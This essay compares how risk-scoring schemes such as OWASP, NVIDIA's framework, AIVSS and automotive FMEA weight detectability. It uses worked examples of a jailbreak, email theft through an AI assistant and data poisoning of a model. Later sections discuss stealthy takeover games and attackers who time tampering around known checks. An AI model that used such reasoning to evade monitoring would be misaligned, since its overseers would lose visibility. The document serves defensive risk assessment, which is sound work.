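Rating a fault as latent instead of easily detectable adds 1.5 to the last bracket. If predictability is at its lowest, this raises the bracket from 1 to 2.5 and multiplies the score by 2.5. If predictability is at its highest, it raises the bracket from 2.5 to 4 and multiplies the score by 1.6. For a hazard with the highest frequency and severity, detection alone can account for 24 of the 64 points.

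This is enough to reverse the order of the jailbreak and the email theft. Suppose Attack A, the public jailbreak, has high probability (4), transient duration (0.5), instantaneous onset (2), easy detection (0.5) and uniform predictability (1). It scores 4 × 2.5 × 1.5 = 15. Suppose Attack B, the email theft, has medium probability (3), intermittent duration (1), and the same onset and predictability as Attack A. It scores 3 × 3 × 1.5 = 13.5 if the company can easily detect it, which ranks it below the jailbreak, but 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 if it counts as latent, which ranks it above.

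If the analyst also changed Attack B's duration to permanent because nobody is there to stop the theft, its score would rise further, to 3 × 4 × 3 = 36. This would double count the lack of monitoring, which would raise the score through both duration and detectability.

A bigger weakness is that the longer formula has no term for the amount of harm. Simkin and colleagues define severity as impact, but they calculate it from how long a hazard lasts and how fast it starts. A permanent, instantaneous fault in a film recommender gets the same severity as one in a weapons system. A minor hazard that is hard to detect could therefore score higher than a disastrous one that is easy to detect, and the large detection term makes this more likely. NVIDIA does consider the setting in an earlier step, which puts each product into one of five categories based on its intended use, its capabilities and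 how autonomously it operates. The category determines who has to approve the product. Detection is not one of the criteria, so the detection term, which can more than double a hazard's score, has no direct effect on the level of oversight.

Simkin and colleagues break risk into parts because they think engineers learn little from the exact size of a single risk, while a common scale helps them compare different kinds of risk and choose between controls. They judge each control by which part of the risk it reduces. In their example of a model that could spread disinformation, blocking toxic prompts reduces likelihood, limiting the rate of requests slows the onset, and an invisible watermark on the output makes the content easier to detect. Under a plain likelihood × impact score, the watermark would lower the score only if an analyst decided that it reduced likelihood or impact.

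The numbers in the example are less helpful. No combination of the published values can produce the initial score of 49, and the nearest possible score is 48. If that came from 4 × 4 × (2 + 1), a watermark that turned a latent fault into an easily detectable one would by itself cut the score to 4 × 4 × (0.5 + 1) = 24. The example puts the risk after all three controls at 5 but doesn't show how much each control contributed.

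NVIDIA also uses "detection" to mean several things. The framework's "Hazard detection" section mainly describes tests that find a model's flaws, along with watermarks that identify AI output later. The framework lists software that spots and blocks misuse while the model is running as a way to slow a hazard's onset, and withdrawing access after someone detects misuse as a way to shorten its duration. A company that improved its live monitoring might therefore get most of the credit under severity and little under detectability. NVIDIA doesn't specify whose monitoring determines whether something is "hard to detect" or how quickly that monitoring has to succeed.

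Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at the non-profit SaferAI raise a similar complaint in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which assesses the published frameworks of twelve AI companies against 65 criteria. They found it unclear how NVIDIA arrives at its component scores and gave it 0% on the relevant criterion. They judged only the published frameworks, so NVIDIA may have unpublished internal guidance. But an outsider can't tell whether one NVIDIA team would give an attack a 0.5 and another would give it a 2, and that difference matters more in this formula than in almost any other.

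### Opacity in AIVSS

AIVSS, also from OWASP, is a scoring system for AI agents. Version 0.8 has no term for how hard an attack is to notice. The closest factor is Opacity, one of ten that describe the agent. An agent gets 0 for Opacity if its logs let someone trace everything it did, 0.5 if the logs are partial or its reasoning is a black box, and 1 if nobody can work out why it took an action. The other nine factors include autonomy, access to tools, long-term memory and the ability to modify itself.

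The calculation starts from a base score out of 10 under CVSS v4.0. The ten factors then fill part of the gap between that score and 10:

uplift = (10 − base score) × (sum of the ten factors ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS score = (base score + uplift) × mitigation factor

The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists and 0.5 if the flaw is only theoretical. With a base score of 6.0 and a working demonstration, going from no opacity to full opacity adds 4 × 0.1 × 0.97, or about 0.39 points, before mitigation. With a base score of 9.0, the same change adds about 0.10.

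In OWASP's worked examples, Opacity usually changes the score very little. The nine highest-scoring examples all have the maximum Opacity of 1. The table shows the scores for five of them recalculated with Opacity at 0.

| Example | Base score | Score as published | Score with Opacity at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool misuse | 9.4 | 9.9 | 9.9 |
| Cascading failures | 7.1 | 9.4 | 9.1 |
| Water treatment agent fed false data | 6.9 | 9.2 | 8.9 |
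| Poisoned memory | 5.8 | 8.9 | 8.4 |
| Untraceability | 5.3 | 8.3 | 7.8 |

OWASP tells users to go by severity band and ignore differences within a band. The high band runs from 7.0 to 8.9 and the critical band starts at 9.0, so the water treatment agent is the only one of the nine examples that changes band. In the untraceability example, missing logs make an investigation impossible. OWASP describes the lack of observability as the core of the problem, yet an agent with perfect traceability would score only half a point less.

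Opacity is also closer to traceability than to detectability. One of OWASP's attack scenarios is nearly the same as Attack B, including the deleted email. Deleting the evidence makes the theft harder to notice but doesn't change the agent's design, so by the written definition it adds nothing to Opacity. Two of the worked examples depart from that definition. OWASP justifies the full rating for a deepfake used to extort a chief executive by saying that the deception is designed to be undetectable, and for a compromised software library by saying that it looks just like the genuine one. Both reasons describe the attack rather than the agent's design, so an assessor who copied them would be using Opacity to score stealth.

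Monitoring might have a much larger effect through the mitigation factor, which is 1 if defences are weak or absent, 0.83 if partial and 0.67 if strong. OWASP accepts defences that demonstrably reduce how exploitable a flaw is or how much harm it does, but its definitions of the three levels don't mention monitoring. If an assessor counted excellent monitoring as strong mitigation, the score for the poisoned memory example would fall from 8.9 to 5.9, compared with 8.4 if the same monitoring counted only as better traceability.

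An assessor could easily defend either choice. Strong mitigation has to be validated and consistently enforceable, and it should block the action by default if the defence fails. Software that holds an agent's outgoing files until someone approves them might qualify, while a weekly review of its logs probably wouldn't. An assessor who counted the same logs under both Opacity and mitigation would give the company credit for them twice, and AIVSS has no rule against this.

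### How the weights compare

The next table compares the schemes. The last column shows the change in score divided by the length of the scale, because a point means something different in each scheme.

| Scheme | Where detection enters | Change from easiest to hardest case | Share of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP Risk Rating | One of eight likelihood factors | 1.0 on likelihood, from 0 to 9 | 11% |
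| TARA example by Wynn and colleagues | A criterion with zero weight | None | 0% |
| MITRE custom calculator | A factor with a weight of 0.1 | 0.2, on a scale from 1 to 3 | 10% |
| NVIDIA formula by Simkin and colleagues | Part of a multiplier | Up to 24, on a scale from 1 to 64 | Up to 38% |
| OWASP AIVSS | Opacity, one of ten agent factors | 0.39 at a base score of 6.0, 0.10 at 9.0 | 4% and 1% |

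The schemes also differ in which attacks' scores rise most when the attack is hard to notice. In the OWASP Risk Rating and MITRE's custom calculator, every attack's score rises by the same number of points. In NVIDIA's formula, the increase is 1.5 × frequency × severity, so it is largest for hazards that already score high. In AIVSS, the increase shrinks as the base score rises and reaches zero at a base score of 10.

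AIVSS scores are capped at 10, so a flaw that already scores 9.4 has only 0.6 points left to divide among ten factors. Opacity therefore counts least where the potential damage is greatest. This does no harm if a team only wants to know which flaws are critical, but opacity barely helps a team choose between two critical flaws. NVIDIA's formula at least distinguishes a frequent, lasting hazard that someone would notice from one that nobody would.

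The weights also determine how detectability trades off against other factors. In the OWASP Risk Rating, having no logs instead of active detection adds as much to the score as having an automated attack tool instead of a purely theoretical attack. In MITRE's custom example, stealth has a third of the weight of likelihood. In NVIDIA's formula, changing a hazard from easily detectable to latent can outweigh a doubling of its frequency. The published descriptions don't derive any of these trade-offs from data on how long attacks go unnoticed or how much damage they do before detection.

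### Schemes with no detection term

CVSS v4.0, on which AIVSS builds, has no detection term in its base score. Five of its eleven base metrics describe how an attack works: where the attacker has to be, how complex the attack is, what conditions and privileges it needs, and whether a user has to do something. The other six cover loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability, first in the vulnerable system and then in any systems beyond it. Leaving detection out of such a score makes practical sense because a supplier or public database publishes one base score for everyone who uses the software, and those users have very different monitoring.

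Stealth can still affect a CVSS score indirectly, and may lower it. In the poisoned memory example from AIVSS, a disgruntled employee corrupts the database that a company's public relations agent relies on for information. OWASP rates the attack as highly complex because corrupting the database "without detection is complex", and high complexity lowers the base score. This is reasonable as a measure of likelihood, since an attack that has to stay hidden is harder to carry out. But once the attack succeeds, being hidden makes it worse for the company, and the base score has no metric for this.

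Nagaraja and Bahsi's scale for the healthcare assistant works similarly. An attack that needs stealth can get a 2 for likelihood, while one that takes only moderate effort gets a 3. With an impact of 4, the scores would be 8 and 12. An analyst who used the scale without thinking about detection could lower an attack's score because it needs stealth, without ever raising the score if the attack achieves it.

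STRIDE-AI has no separate detection term either. The email attack that got its test chatbot to print passwords scored 20 (likelihood 4 × impact 5) before the researchers added defences. Suppose they had instead installed only a monitor that noticed every successful attack within a minute. The attack would succeed just as often, so its likelihood would still be 4, and the score would stay at 20 unless the analyst lowered the impact rating.

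But the analyst could reasonably argue that a leaked password does less damage if the company resets it a minute later, and lower the impact to 3. The score would then be 12, and the risk would drop from critical to high. That 8-point change is a third of the length of the 1-to-25 scale, several times the effect of detection in the standard OWASP Risk Rating. Leaving out a detection term therefore lets whoever grades the impact decide how much detection counts, and readers of the final score can't tell what that person assumed about monitoring.

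## How detection changes expected harm

When an analyst lowers an impact rating because someone would notice the attack quickly, they are guessing how much harm the attack does each day it goes unnoticed. Stating that guess in dollars makes it easier to check and shows where detection belongs in a risk score.

### The calculation

Suppose attackers make *a* attempts a year, and each would succeed with probability *p* if nobody stopped it. Without intervention, a × p attacks would succeed each year on average. Some monitoring can stop an attack before it does any harm. For example, a filter can withhold the model's answer, or a program can hold an outgoing file until an employee approves it. If the defender detects and stops an attack at this stage with probability *q*, then a × p × (1 − q) attacks do harm each year on average.

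Each of those has an immediate cost, *F*, and may cost a further *h* for every day that it goes unnoticed. If *T* is the average time to detection in days, one harmful attack costs F + h × T, and the full calculation is:

yearly expected loss = a × p × (1 − q) × (F + h × T)

The probability *q* is close to detectability measured up to the moment harm begins, but *q* also requires the defender to act in time. An alert that someone reads the next morning, after harm has begun, does not raise *q*, though it may shorten *T*.

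The table applies the formula to the three attacks, using invented figures.

| | A: public jailbreak | B: theft by email | C: data poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year (*a*) | 200 | 20 | 0.1 |
| Chance of success if not stopped (*p*) | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Chance of being stopped before harm (*q*) | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Immediate loss (*F*) | $5,000 | $10,000 | $0 |
| Loss per unnoticed day (*h*) | $0 | $1,000 | $5,000 |
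| Days to detection (*T*) | Makes no difference | 30 | 200 |
| Harmful attacks a year | 10 | 4 | 0.05 |
| Loss per harmful attack | $5,000 | $40,000 | $1,000,000 |
| **Yearly expected loss** | **$50,000** | **$160,000** | **$50,000** |

Attack A does all its harm when the model answers. Each theft in Attack B costs $10,000 at once and another $30,000 over the month before anyone notices. Attack C succeeds only once in twenty years and costs nothing on the first day, but by day 200 the poisoned model's bad decisions have cost a million dollars.

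If the company counted only immediate losses, A would stay at $50,000, B would fall to $40,000 and C would fall to zero. The jailbreak would then rank first and the poisoning would drop off the list. Time to detection accounts for three quarters of B's expected loss and all of C's.

Expected loss also leaves out a difference between A and C. Ten losses of $5,000 a year are a routine expense, while a single loss of a million dollars could close a small company. Such a company has reason to rank C above A because of the size of the loss, but the same reason would apply to a million-dollar attack that everyone noticed immediately.

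### What early and late detection are worth

Early detection raises *q*, which reduces the number of harmful attacks, so it belongs with likelihood. Late detection shortens *T*, which reduces the harm from each attack, so it belongs with impact. The next table shows how each kind of detection would change the expected harm from the three attacks.

| Improvement | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $50,000 | $160,000 | $50,000 |
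| Stop half of the harmful attacks before they do harm | $25,000 | $80,000 | $25,000 |
| Halve the time to detection | $50,000 | $100,000 | $25,000 |
| Notice every attack as soon as harm begins | $50,000 | $40,000 | $0 |

Late detection does not reduce expected harm in this calculation when the harm is instant and irreversible. If a model has given someone a dangerous recipe, a report the next day can't undo the disclosure. A scheme that gives every hard-to-notice attack a higher score, regardless of the kind of harm, will therefore overrate some attacks like A. The OWASP Risk Rating has a different flaw because it counts intrusion detection only under likelihood, which suits *q* but not *T*.

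Some harm looks instant but comes later. A leaked password, for example, does no damage until someone uses it. Before setting *h* to zero, an analyst should ask whether the defender could still prevent part of the loss after noticing the attack.

The formula also assumes that every unnoticed day costs the same, which is often wrong. Suppose the thief in Attack B copies everything worth having in the first three days. Each theft then costs $13,000, and the yearly loss is $52,000 whether the company notices on day 15 or day 30. The company would have to notice within three days to save anything. With a poisoned model, the daily loss may instead grow as more departments rely on the model.

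Noticing an attack doesn't stop it. If the company needed another five days after noticing Attack B to shut off the email assistant, and files kept leaving until then, the attack would cost an extra $20,000 a year. The analyst should then multiply *h* by the whole time until the loss stops. Sometimes the loss stops without any detection, as when a company retrains a poisoned model from clean data for unrelated reasons.

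### Counting the same delay twice

Suppose an analyst gives Attack C the highest impact rating because it would cost a million dollars, then raises the score again under the scheme's detection term because the poisoning would be hard to notice. This counts the delay in detection twice, because the million-dollar estimate already assumes that the attack goes unnoticed for 200 days. If the company noticed it on the first day, it would cost $5,000.

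If the detection term doubled C's score, the analyst would be treating C as a $100,000 risk and ranking it well above A, although the two have the same expected loss.

The company can avoid this by grading impact over the realistic time to detection and leaving out the detection term. Or it can grade impact as if someone notices the attack within, for example, a day, and use the detection term to account for any harm after that. Either method works if everyone uses the same one, but impact scales rarely specify how long an attack is assumed to last. A note beside the rating, such as "assumes 200 days unnoticed", would let a later reader see whether a detection term is still needed.

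Early detection can cause a similar error in the opposite direction. Suppose testers try the jailbreak in Attack A against a system with its filter switched on and find that 5% of attempts work. That figure already includes the filter's effect, so an analyst who enters it as *p* and then applies a *q* of 0.5 for the filter counts its effect twice and gets an expected loss of $25,000, half the correct figure.

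### Deterrence and learning

The formula treats the number of attempts as fixed, but attackers tend to avoid techniques that get them caught. If a visible check on outgoing files deterred half the people who would have tried Attack B, *a* would fall from 20 to 10 and the expected loss from $160,000 to $80,000, even if the check never stopped a theft.

The size of this effect depends on what the attacker has to lose. Someone who tries a jailbreak from a throwaway account risks only the account, while an employee who tampers with training data risks a job and possibly prosecution. The attacker also has to know or suspect that someone is watching.

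Deterrence can move attacks elsewhere. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), a report from Mandiant, Google's business for investigating break-ins, describes spies who deliberately target virtual private networks and routers because these devices usually lack the monitoring software found on ordinary computers. If attackers choose poorly monitored targets, low detectability raises the number of attempts as well as the harm from each one. A company that watches its email assistant more closely may see fewer thefts by email but more through some other tool, in which case its total loss will fall by less than the figures for Attack B suggest.

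Detection also lets a company find out how a theft worked and block the method. Suppose that Attack B's four successes a year come at random times, and that the company blocks the technique completely as soon as it notices the first theft. If it took 30 days to notice that theft, it would suffer about 1.3 thefts in the first year instead of 4, and lose about $52,000 instead of $160,000. If it took 200 days, it would still suffer about 3 thefts. These estimates are optimistic, because attackers can often reword a blocked instruction and try again.

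Late detection has some value even for Attack A, because the company can learn from it. Reading yesterday's logs may reveal a prompt that hundreds of other people are about to try, though it won't undo a harmful answer. Learning is worth much less for Attack C, which this company would expect to suffer once in twenty years. Other companies might benefit more if this one published what it found.

A team can include both effects by adjusting *a* and *p*, but it should check where those numbers came from. If it estimated *a* from attacks on systems with similar monitoring, the estimate already includes some deterrence, and reducing it further for deterrence would be another case of double counting.

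### Hidden faults in safety engineering

Safety engineers have a standard way to calculate the cost of not noticing a problem. Consider a storage tank with an emergency valve that should close if the tank is about to overfill. If the valve has stuck open, nothing happens and nobody knows until the tank overfills or someone tests the valve. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, a set of lecture slides from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, call this a "dangerous undetected" failure. If such faults occur at a rate λ, and engineers test the valve at intervals of τ, the share of time for which it is out of action without anyone knowing is:

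average unavailability ≈ λ × τ ÷ 2

The 2 is there because a fault is about equally likely to start at any point between two tests, so on average it has lasted half the interval when the next test reveals it. The approximation works if faults are rare, tests find every fault, and repairs are quick.

Lundteigen and Rausand consider a component that has two faults per million hours and is tested once a year. The component would pass about 56 yearly tests before one found a fault. By their formula, it is still out of action 0.9% of the time on average, or 77 hours a year. Monthly tests would cut that to about 6 hours, although the component would fail just as often.

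The same reasoning gives *T* when a company checks for attacks only at fixed intervals. In Attack C, *T* would be 200 days if the company checked its model every 400 days with a perfectly reliable test. If it checked every 90 days, *T* would be 45 days and the expected loss would fall from $50,000 to $11,250.

Real checks sometimes miss attacks, which lengthens *T*. For example, each weekly email review has a 40% chance of catching Attack B. The first review comes half a week after the theft begins, on average, and reviews that miss the attack add another one and a half weeks on average. The average total is therefore 14 days, which would make Attack B's expected loss $96,000.

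That calculation assumes that every new review has a fresh chance of success. But some faults stay hidden no matter how often engineers test. SINTEF's *Reliability Prediction Method for Safety Instrumented Systems* (2010), a handbook from a Norwegian research institute, calls these "test independent failures". For example, if engineers test a gas detector by feeding gas through a special port, the test can't reveal that the main ports are blocked. SINTEF adds a separate probability for such failures because testing more often doesn't reduce them.

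A poisoned model can have the same problem if the trigger never appears in the company's test inputs. Suppose the tests can never find a quarter of the possible triggers, and that a model with one of those triggers stays in use for 800 days before the company replaces it. If the company tests every 90 days and reliably finds the other triggers, the average *T* is about 234 days and the expected loss is about $58,000. Testing every week would reduce the loss only to about $51,000. The company would do better to write different tests, or to check where its training data came from.

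### FlipIt, a game of stealthy takeover

Unlike a mechanical fault, an attacker might wait until an inspection is over before acting. *FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013) analyses this problem as a game in which an attacker and a defender compete for control of something such as a password, a secret key or a whole network.

Either player can move at any time, and every move carries a penalty. A move takes control, or keeps it if the player already has it. Neither player sees the other's moves, so in the basic game a defender can only find out who is in control by moving and taking the penalty. Each player's score is the share of time they are in control minus their average penalty for moving.

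In the simplest version, each player starts at a random time and then moves at regular intervals. If the defender moves at least as often as the attacker, the attacker's share of control is the defender's interval divided by twice the attacker's interval. If the attacker strikes every 90 days and the defender resets the system every 30, the attacker is in control for 30 ÷ 180, or a sixth, of the time. This is the hidden-fault formula with a fault rate of one per 90 days and an inspection interval of 30 days.

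In FlipIt, the attacker can also decide to stop playing. Suppose a takeover costs the attacker as much as ten days of control is worth. If the defender resets every 18 days, a takeover at a random time yields at most nine days of control on average, so a rational attacker gives up. The threshold is a reset every 20 days. Resets deter the attacker only by making attacks unprofitable, so the defender doesn't need to identify or punish anyone.

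The threshold is stricter if the attacker can tell when the defender last moved. Such an attacker can strike just after each reset and keep control until the next one. Bowers, van Dijk and colleagues show in *Defending Against the Unknown Enemy* that the defender then has to move twice as often, or more than once every ten days in the example. The quarterly model checks for Attack C have the same problem. Someone who knew the schedule could tamper with the model just after a check, which would double *T* to 90 days and the expected loss to $22,500.

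A defender can instead move at unpredictable times. van Dijk and colleagues prove that if the defender's chance of moving in the next hour is always the same, knowing the time of the last move doesn't help the attacker. Bowers and colleagues report that a defender using this approach can score only about 0.13 out of a possible 1 when both sides' moves cost the same, but 0.75 when the attacker's moves cost four times as much as the defender's. Random checks therefore help most when they cost the defender little and break-ins cost the attacker a lot.

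Both papers also conclude that any information about the opponent's moves helps a player, and they advise defenders to monitor their systems frequently so that they can time their own moves better. *When to Reset Your Keys* (2016) argues that the original game relies on detailed knowledge of the attacker, which a defender may be unable to verify beforehand, so it has the defender learn the timing from partial feedback. *QFlip* (2019) uses reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error, for the same purpose.

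FlipIt suits Attack C much better than Attack A. It measures harm by time in control, which corresponds to *h*, and has no equivalent of *F*. Van Dijk and colleagues say that it models attackers who want lasting control rather than those on a one-time mission. Control in FlipIt is all or nothing, and *BG-FlipIn* (2025) keeps this rule when it extends the game to include insiders. In Attack B, by contrast, the attacker controls only some of the assistant's actions and keeps the stolen files after the company regains control.

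### How long attacks go unnoticed in practice

The two best-known sources for *T* give very different values. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) puts the median time that intruders spent in a network before anyone noticed at 14 days, up from 11 the year before. SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026), a news summary of IBM's annual study of data breaches, gives an average of 183 days to identify a breach and another 64 to contain it.

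A short time to detection is not always a sign of good monitoring, because attackers sometimes reveal themselves. Mandiant's figures come from its own investigations of targeted attacks during 2025, which took more than 500,000 hours. Victims discovered the attack themselves in 52% of all cases, and first learned of it from outsiders in 34% and from the attackers in 14%. Many of the attacks were ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's files and have to announce themselves to get paid. Victims learned of the attack from the attacker in 44% of ransomware cases.

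Attackers who want to stay hidden usually manage it for much longer. Mandiant gives a median of 122 days both for espionage and for North Korean IT workers who get hired under false identities. Cases involving BRICKSTORM, a program that gives spies a hidden way back into a network, lasted 393 days on average. Kutscher contrasts criminal groups that aim for immediate impact with spies who aim for persistence, which roughly matches the difference between attacks with a large *F* and attacks with a large *h* × *T*. For an attack like C, 122 or 393 days is a better starting point than 14.

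The formula also needs the average time to detection, not the median. If nine thefts in ten came to light after 14 days and the tenth after 400, the median would be 14 days but the average would be about 53. Using the median would put Attack B's expected loss at about $96,000 instead of $250,000.

The 2026 edition of IBM's study uses interviews with people at 602 organisations that know they have suffered a breach. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025), which explains the method in more detail, drew on 3,470 interviews at 600 organisations. It excluded very small and very large breaches, so the ones it covers exposed between 2,960 and 113,620 records. The sample wasn't random, so the results have no margins of error, and IBM believes the sample leaned towards organisations with more mature security programmes.

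In this study, the average cost of a breach in 2026 was $4.32 million when organisations identified and contained it within 200 days, and $5.65 million when they took longer. The comparison can't establish how much of that difference is due to speed, although SecureWorld attributes almost all of it to speed. Complicated breaches probably take longer to find and would cost more anyway, and a long investigation is one of the costs IBM counts. In the 2025 figures, breaches that attackers disclosed took slightly less time to identify than those that outsiders reported (183 days against 190), yet they cost more ($5.08 million against $4.43 million).

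The study also doesn't give a usable value for *h*. IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) restates the average cost of $4.99 million as $1,100 per hour. That is roughly the total divided by the number of hours in the 183 days it takes to identify a breach, which spreads the immediate loss over the whole period. The same method would give Attack B a daily loss of $1,333 instead of the true $1,000, and would wrongly suggest that detecting the theft at once would prevent the entire loss.

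Figures for attacks on AI systems are scarcer. In IBM's 2026 study, about one in five organisations had suffered an attack on an AI model or application. The average loss was $5.89 million for prompt injection and $6.07 million for model inversion, in which an attacker reconstructs private training data from a model's answers. These averages don't separate immediate losses from those that build up over time, so they can't show how much money faster detection would have saved. In the 2025 study, 8% of the organisations IBM surveyed weren't sure whether their breach had involved an AI system.

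Both sources leave out attacks that nobody ever finds, which is their most serious gap. Suppose a company suffers four thefts like Attack B in a year. It notices three after 14 days each, and the fourth continues undetected for two years until the company happens to replace its email assistant. The company's records will show three thefts, an average time to detection of 14 days and a loss of $72,000. The true loss is $812,000, including $740,000 from the theft that isn't in the records.

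A company that finds an old intrusion may not be able to tell when it began. Mandiant notes that many organisations keep logs for only 90 days, which is too short to show how an intruder got in a year earlier. Better monitoring can also make the published figures look worse, at least for a while. If a company that usually finds intrusions after 14 days installs a new tool and discovers two that are 700 days old, its average time to detection rises even though it has become better at noticing attacks.

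## Multiplying, tabulating or reporting detection separately

Manufacturers have scored detection for decades using failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), and their experience shows what can go wrong when a detection term has a lot of weight. FMEA began in a US military standard, and Ford brought it to the car industry in the 1970s, according to Barsalou's *Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority* (2022).

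An FMEA team lists the ways a product or manufacturing process could fail and gives each failure three ratings from 1 to 10. Severity is how bad the effect would be, and occurrence is how often the cause arises. Detection is how likely the existing checks are to miss the problem, so a 10 means they have almost no chance of catching it. The team then multiplies the ratings:

risk priority number = severity × occurrence × detection

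Suppose a welding machine with the wrong current setting makes weak seat brackets. If severity is 8, occurrence is 3, and detection is 7 because an inspector only looks at the finished part, the risk priority number is 168. Pulling on every bracket with a test rig might cut the detection score to 2 and the risk priority number to 48.

Multiplying by a detection rating suits a factory because a bracket that fails inspection never reaches a customer. *An Assessment of RPN Prioritization* (2005) describes the rating as the likelihood of detection in later tests, so it measures early detection. Time to detection matters most for Attack B, the email theft, and Attack C, the data poisoning, but FMEA's basic formula has no separate term for it. The rating scale is also too short. A check that misses one weak bracket in a thousand should cut the expected harm by a factor of 1,000, but lowering the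 rating from 10 to 1 cuts the score only by a factor of 10.

### Two failures that both score 100

Suppose one failure could kill a driver, but it is rare and the factory has a middling chance of catching it. Its ratings for severity, occurrence and detection are 10, 2 and 5. Another failure causes a rattle that few drivers would notice, but it is fairly common and the factory never catches it, so its ratings are 2, 5 and 10. Both have a risk priority number of 100, so an engineer working down the list has no reason to deal with the deadly one first.

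These ratings are ordinal, like the 1 to 5 grades for AI attacks, and a death is far more than five times as bad as a rattle. Multiplying severity by detection can give a trivial failure the same score as a deadly one just because the trivial failure is hard to detect.

*An Assessment of RPN Prioritization* criticises the use of ordinal ratings as quantities, these misleading ties, gaps in the scale and uneven sensitivity. The 1,000 possible combinations of ratings give only 120 different products, with none between 900 and 1,000. Raising detection from 5 to 6 adds 1 point if severity and occurrence are both 1, and 100 points if they are both 10.

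The car industry's older method included a partial remedy. It required attention to any failure with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever its risk priority number, according to Quality Digest (2020).

Dropping the detection rating would not solve the problem, because grids of frequency and severity have similar faults. Cox (2008) finds in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* that typical grids can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%. They can do worse than chance when frequent hazards tend to be mild and rare ones severe. Attacks A, B and C follow this pattern, since the public jailbreak is common and does fairly little damage, while the data poisoning is rare and does a great deal.

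Some researchers would therefore replace the arithmetic. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) proposes RISKEE, a quantitative tool based on diagrams of the steps in an attack. In *A new approach for evaluation of risk priorities of failure modes*, Franceschini and Galetto (2001) rank failures using qualitative ratings, without converting the ratings to numbers.

### The car industry's lookup table

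In June 2019 the Automotive Industry Action Group (AIAG), a US-based industry body, and its German counterpart, the VDA, published a joint FMEA handbook. AIAG (2019) announced that the handbook replaces the risk priority number with a lookup table called Action Priority. The two bodies produced a joint handbook partly because suppliers to both European and North American car makers had needed two different sets of rating tables, according to *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (2023) from VDA QMC, the VDA's quality centre. Gray (2019), in *AIAG & VDA FMEA Handbook*, objects to the risk priority number because it weights the three ratings equally and gives many different combinations of ratings the same score of 80.

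With Action Priority, a team looks up its three ratings in a table that gives a priority of high, medium or low. For a high priority, the team must act or record a strong reason why its existing controls are enough. For a medium priority it should do one or the other, and for a low priority it may do nothing. Severity counts most, then occurrence, then detection. In the earlier example, the deadly failure gets a medium priority and the rattle gets a low one.

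Barsalou condenses the handbook's table into a single grid. This is the part for severity 9 or 10:

| Occurrence | Detection 1 | Detection 2–4 | Detection 5–6 | Detection 7–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8–10 | High | High | High | High |
| 6–7 | High | High | High | High |
| 4–5 | Medium | High | High | High |
| 2–3 | Low | Low | Medium | High |
| 1 | Low | Low | Low | Low |

Detection makes the most difference to severe failures with an occurrence of 2 or 3, where it can move the priority from low to high. It changes the priority in only eight of the grid's 25 combinations of severity band and occurrence band. Restricting detection to certain combinations seems a better way to limit its influence than giving it a small weight everywhere. The bottom row is harder to defend, because a potentially fatal failure that is very unlikely and impossible to detect gets a low priority.

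The old and new methods can disagree. Ratings of 3, 7 and 10 multiply to 210 but get a low priority under the new method, while 9, 4 and 2 multiply to only 72 and get a high one. Barsalou simulated 10,000 sets of ratings to compare how many actions each method would require. Acting on every risk priority number of 100 or more would require 5,141 actions. Acting only on high priorities would require 3,199, but including medium priorities would raise that to 5,275, which is not significantly different from the total under the old rule. The simulation made all ratings equally common, but they aren't in real products, so the proportions in a real factory would differ.

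The handbook also has a supplementary analysis for monitoring and system response, with its own scales for frequency and monitoring. Gray describes it as a way to analyse systems that combine mechanics and electronics. It is a better model for AI attacks than the ordinary detection rating because it deals with faults in a car already on the road. SAE International (2021) added Action Priority and a version of this analysis to its FMEA standard, though Barsalou notes that SAE still allows teams to use the risk priority number.

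### Medicines and medical devices

Medicine makers have more freedom to leave detection out. The European Medicines Agency's *ICH guideline Q9 (R1) on quality risk management* (2023) defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Detectability is a further factor in "some risk management tools", including an extended form of FMEA. The guideline treats detection controls as important even in methods with no separate detection factor, because they can make harm less likely.

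Its definition of detectability is inconsistent, though. The glossary defines it as the ability to discover a hazard, meaning a potential source of harm, while the section on risk analysis describes it as the ability to detect the harm itself. The difference matters because finding a contaminated batch in the warehouse protects every patient, while learning of it from patients who have fallen ill protects only those who haven't yet taken the medicine.

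The blog post *Detectability in Risk Management is a "Sort of" "Sometimes" thing* describes auditors who read the guideline as recommending a detection rating and told companies to add detectability to scores based on frequency and severity. The post argues that this misreads the guideline, and that many methods already account for detection when they assess existing controls, often under likelihood. The guideline's wording supports the post's interpretation.

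ISO 14971, the international standard for medical devices, also defines risk by the probability and severity of harm. Van Vroonhoven, in *Risk management for medical devices and the new ISO 14971*, explains that a manufacturer can split the probability into two parts:

probability of harm = P1 × P2

P1 is the probability that a hazardous situation arises, and P2 is the probability that it then leads to harm. Suppose a drip pump blocks once in 1,000 uses and one blockage in ten harms a patient, so the probability of harm is 1 in 10,000. An alarm that brought a nurse in time to prevent nine tenths of those injuries would leave P1 unchanged but lower P2 to 1 in 100 and the probability of harm to 1 in 100,000. This method accounts for the alarm without a separate detection rating, but the manufacturer has to estimate how often the alarm would prevent harm.

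Trousil, in *PFMEA, ISO 14971, or Both for Medical Devices?*, argues that detecting a failure does not change the probability of harm, so including detection could make the risk look artificially low. This is true of an alarm that nobody answers in time. But van Vroonhoven counts alarms as protective measures for patients, because they can alert people before harm occurs. Trousil's warning is still useful for teams that multiply detection into the risk score, since a good detection rating can hide a severe harm that the alarm wouldn't prevent.

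### Faults don't try to hide

An engineer can rate occurrence and detection separately because a weak weld is no more likely to occur when the inspector is away. The two are linked for attacks because attackers tend to prefer poorly monitored targets. A company that stopped reviewing outgoing email and changed only Attack B's detection rating would therefore underestimate the increase in risk.

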